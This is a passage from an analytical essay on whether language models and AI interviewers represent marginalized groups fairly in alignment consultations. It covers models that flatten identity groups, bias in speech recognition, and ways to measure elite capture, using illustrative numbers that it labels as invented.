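Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect bad results. Online text is seldom labeled with who wrote it, so a model told to answer as a blind person draws on what sighted people write about blindness as well as what blind people write. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which pushes it toward a group's most typical answer.

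They tested this in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities and four models. They compared the models' answers with what members of each group wrote about themselves, and with what outsiders wrote when imitating those members. For several groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own words. The models' answers were also less varied than the members' answers. Changing the prompts reduced these problems but didn't remove them. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But both causes come from a training method that developers still use.

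Flattening could make elite capture worse. In the invented group of 10,000, 66% of members support a policy, but only 37% of those whom outsiders hear from support it. Suppose a model learns from text by the members who are heard and always gives their most common view. A researcher who asks it to play 1,000 members will get 1,000 opponents of the policy. If it had learned from the whole group, she would get 1,000 supporters. That result would at least match the outcome of Bright's hypothetical vote, but it would still hide the third of members who disagree.

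The experiment compared a group's members with outsiders, not its better-off members with its worse-off ones, so it doesn't settle whether this happens. A model's answers could resemble those of outsiders, the group's professors, or both. To find out, researchers would need to ask a model to answer as, for example, a Black American woman, without mentioning her education, and compare its answers with those of Black American women who did and didn't go to college.

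A model trained on real members' answers avoids some of these problems but can generalize widely from a few people's views. Mushkani also developed a system that predicts how different social groups in Montréal would judge a street, and mapped its predictions across about 45,000 images. The underlying studies involved groups of 12 and 28 residents, who agreed more about a street's visible features than about how inclusive it was. If only two or three of them belonged to a particular group, the map would present their judgment as the group's view of the whole city. It would look much more authoritative than their individual opinions but contain no more information about what the group thinks.

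### Could AI interviewers reach the people others miss?

A more promising idea is to use AI to interview real people. It could talk to them cheaply, in their own language and at any hour. Suppose a human interviewer costs $50 per conversation and an AI interviewer costs $1. A researcher with $10,000 could then interview all 10,000 members of the invented group instead of 200.

An AI interviewer could remove some of the filters described above. If a model had translated the material, OpenAI's participants wouldn't have needed to read English. Someone who had never read about generative AI could have asked what it was, and Huang and colleagues recommend giving more explanation to communities that have had little contact with it. An interviewer could also have asked the person who wrote "No resignation form updated" what they meant, instead of deleting the statement.

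But cheap interviews aren't necessarily representative. If the researcher advertises her interviews on the same websites as before, she will repeat the mistake of the big vaccination surveys. She would do better to spend $2,000 on 2,000 interviews and the other $8,000 on finding people, for example by paying someone to knock on doors with a phone that residents can borrow.

AI interviewers can also filter out some of what people say. Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition works worse for women when they are under-represented in the training data. One study they review compared speakers recorded as male, female or "other". Some models worked better for men and others for women, but none worked best for the "other" group. The study had as few as eight such speakers in some languages, so its results are preliminary. But if a system transcribes some people less accurately,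 it will lose more of what they say, and the researcher may not notice.

Others won't want to talk to a machine. Trans and non-binary users of voice assistants such as Siri deeply distrusted the developers and worried about privacy, according to interviews that Sheppard and colleagues describe. If a county has scored a mother as a risk to her children, she might reasonably refuse to tell the county's chatbot how she is coping.

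A randomized trial could show whether the savings outweigh these drawbacks. Researchers would draw names at random from a group and offer half of those people a human interviewer and the other half an AI one. The sample would include people who are offline, because recruiting only online would leave out most of those for whom the answer matters. Researchers would compare how many better-off and worse-off members finished the interview in each half, and how accurately the summaries reported what they had said.

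### How to measure capture

Researchers would have to compare a model with the better-off and worse-off members of a group separately, before and after a consultation. They could ask a random sample of each to choose among several possible answers, and then count how often the model gives the kind of answer that they prefer. The numbers below are invented, but show how a captured consultation might look:

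| | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off members | 60% | 75% |
| Worse-off members | 60% | 62% |
| People recruited for the consultation (82% better off) | 60% | 73% |
| Whole group (10% better off) | 60% | 63% |

A developer who checked the result with the people it had recruited would see a 13-point improvement, while the group as a whole gained only three points. Recruiting new people to check it won't help if they come through the same filters. Hitzig and colleagues tested their scoring method on 685 of the original participants and on 297 new ones from 31 countries. Both sets of participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than the original participants' quirks, but weaker evidence about people who would never have joined either set.

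Most existing samples are too small to reliably compare people within a marginalized group. In a representative sample of 300 Americans, about 39 would be Black. If half of them had been to college, a researcher would be comparing two groups of about 20. The difference between them would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so even a large bias could go unnoticed. With 3,000 Americans, the margin would be about 10 points. Meta's survey would have had roughly that many if it divided its participants equally among countries. To measure differences within a marginalized group, researchers would need to recruit many more of its members than a proportional sample contains.

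A gap in the table would show that the model serves better-off members better, but not which step caused it. To find out, researchers could repeat the process, changing one step at a time. They could add more varied answers for people to choose from, recruit members who had never heard of language models, keep the criteria that software had deleted, or combine the ratings by a different rule. If changing a step shrinks the gap, that step was at least partly responsible. To examine the developer's own decisions, they would need a record of every proposed change, which members supported it, and whether the company adopted it.

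Preference ratings also aren't enough to detect missing experience. Members may be satisfied with a model's advice on eviction because they don't know it leaves out a deadline. A better test would be to ask people who have been evicted to review the advice and list what it gets wrong. A handful of them might find an error that thousands of raters had missed.
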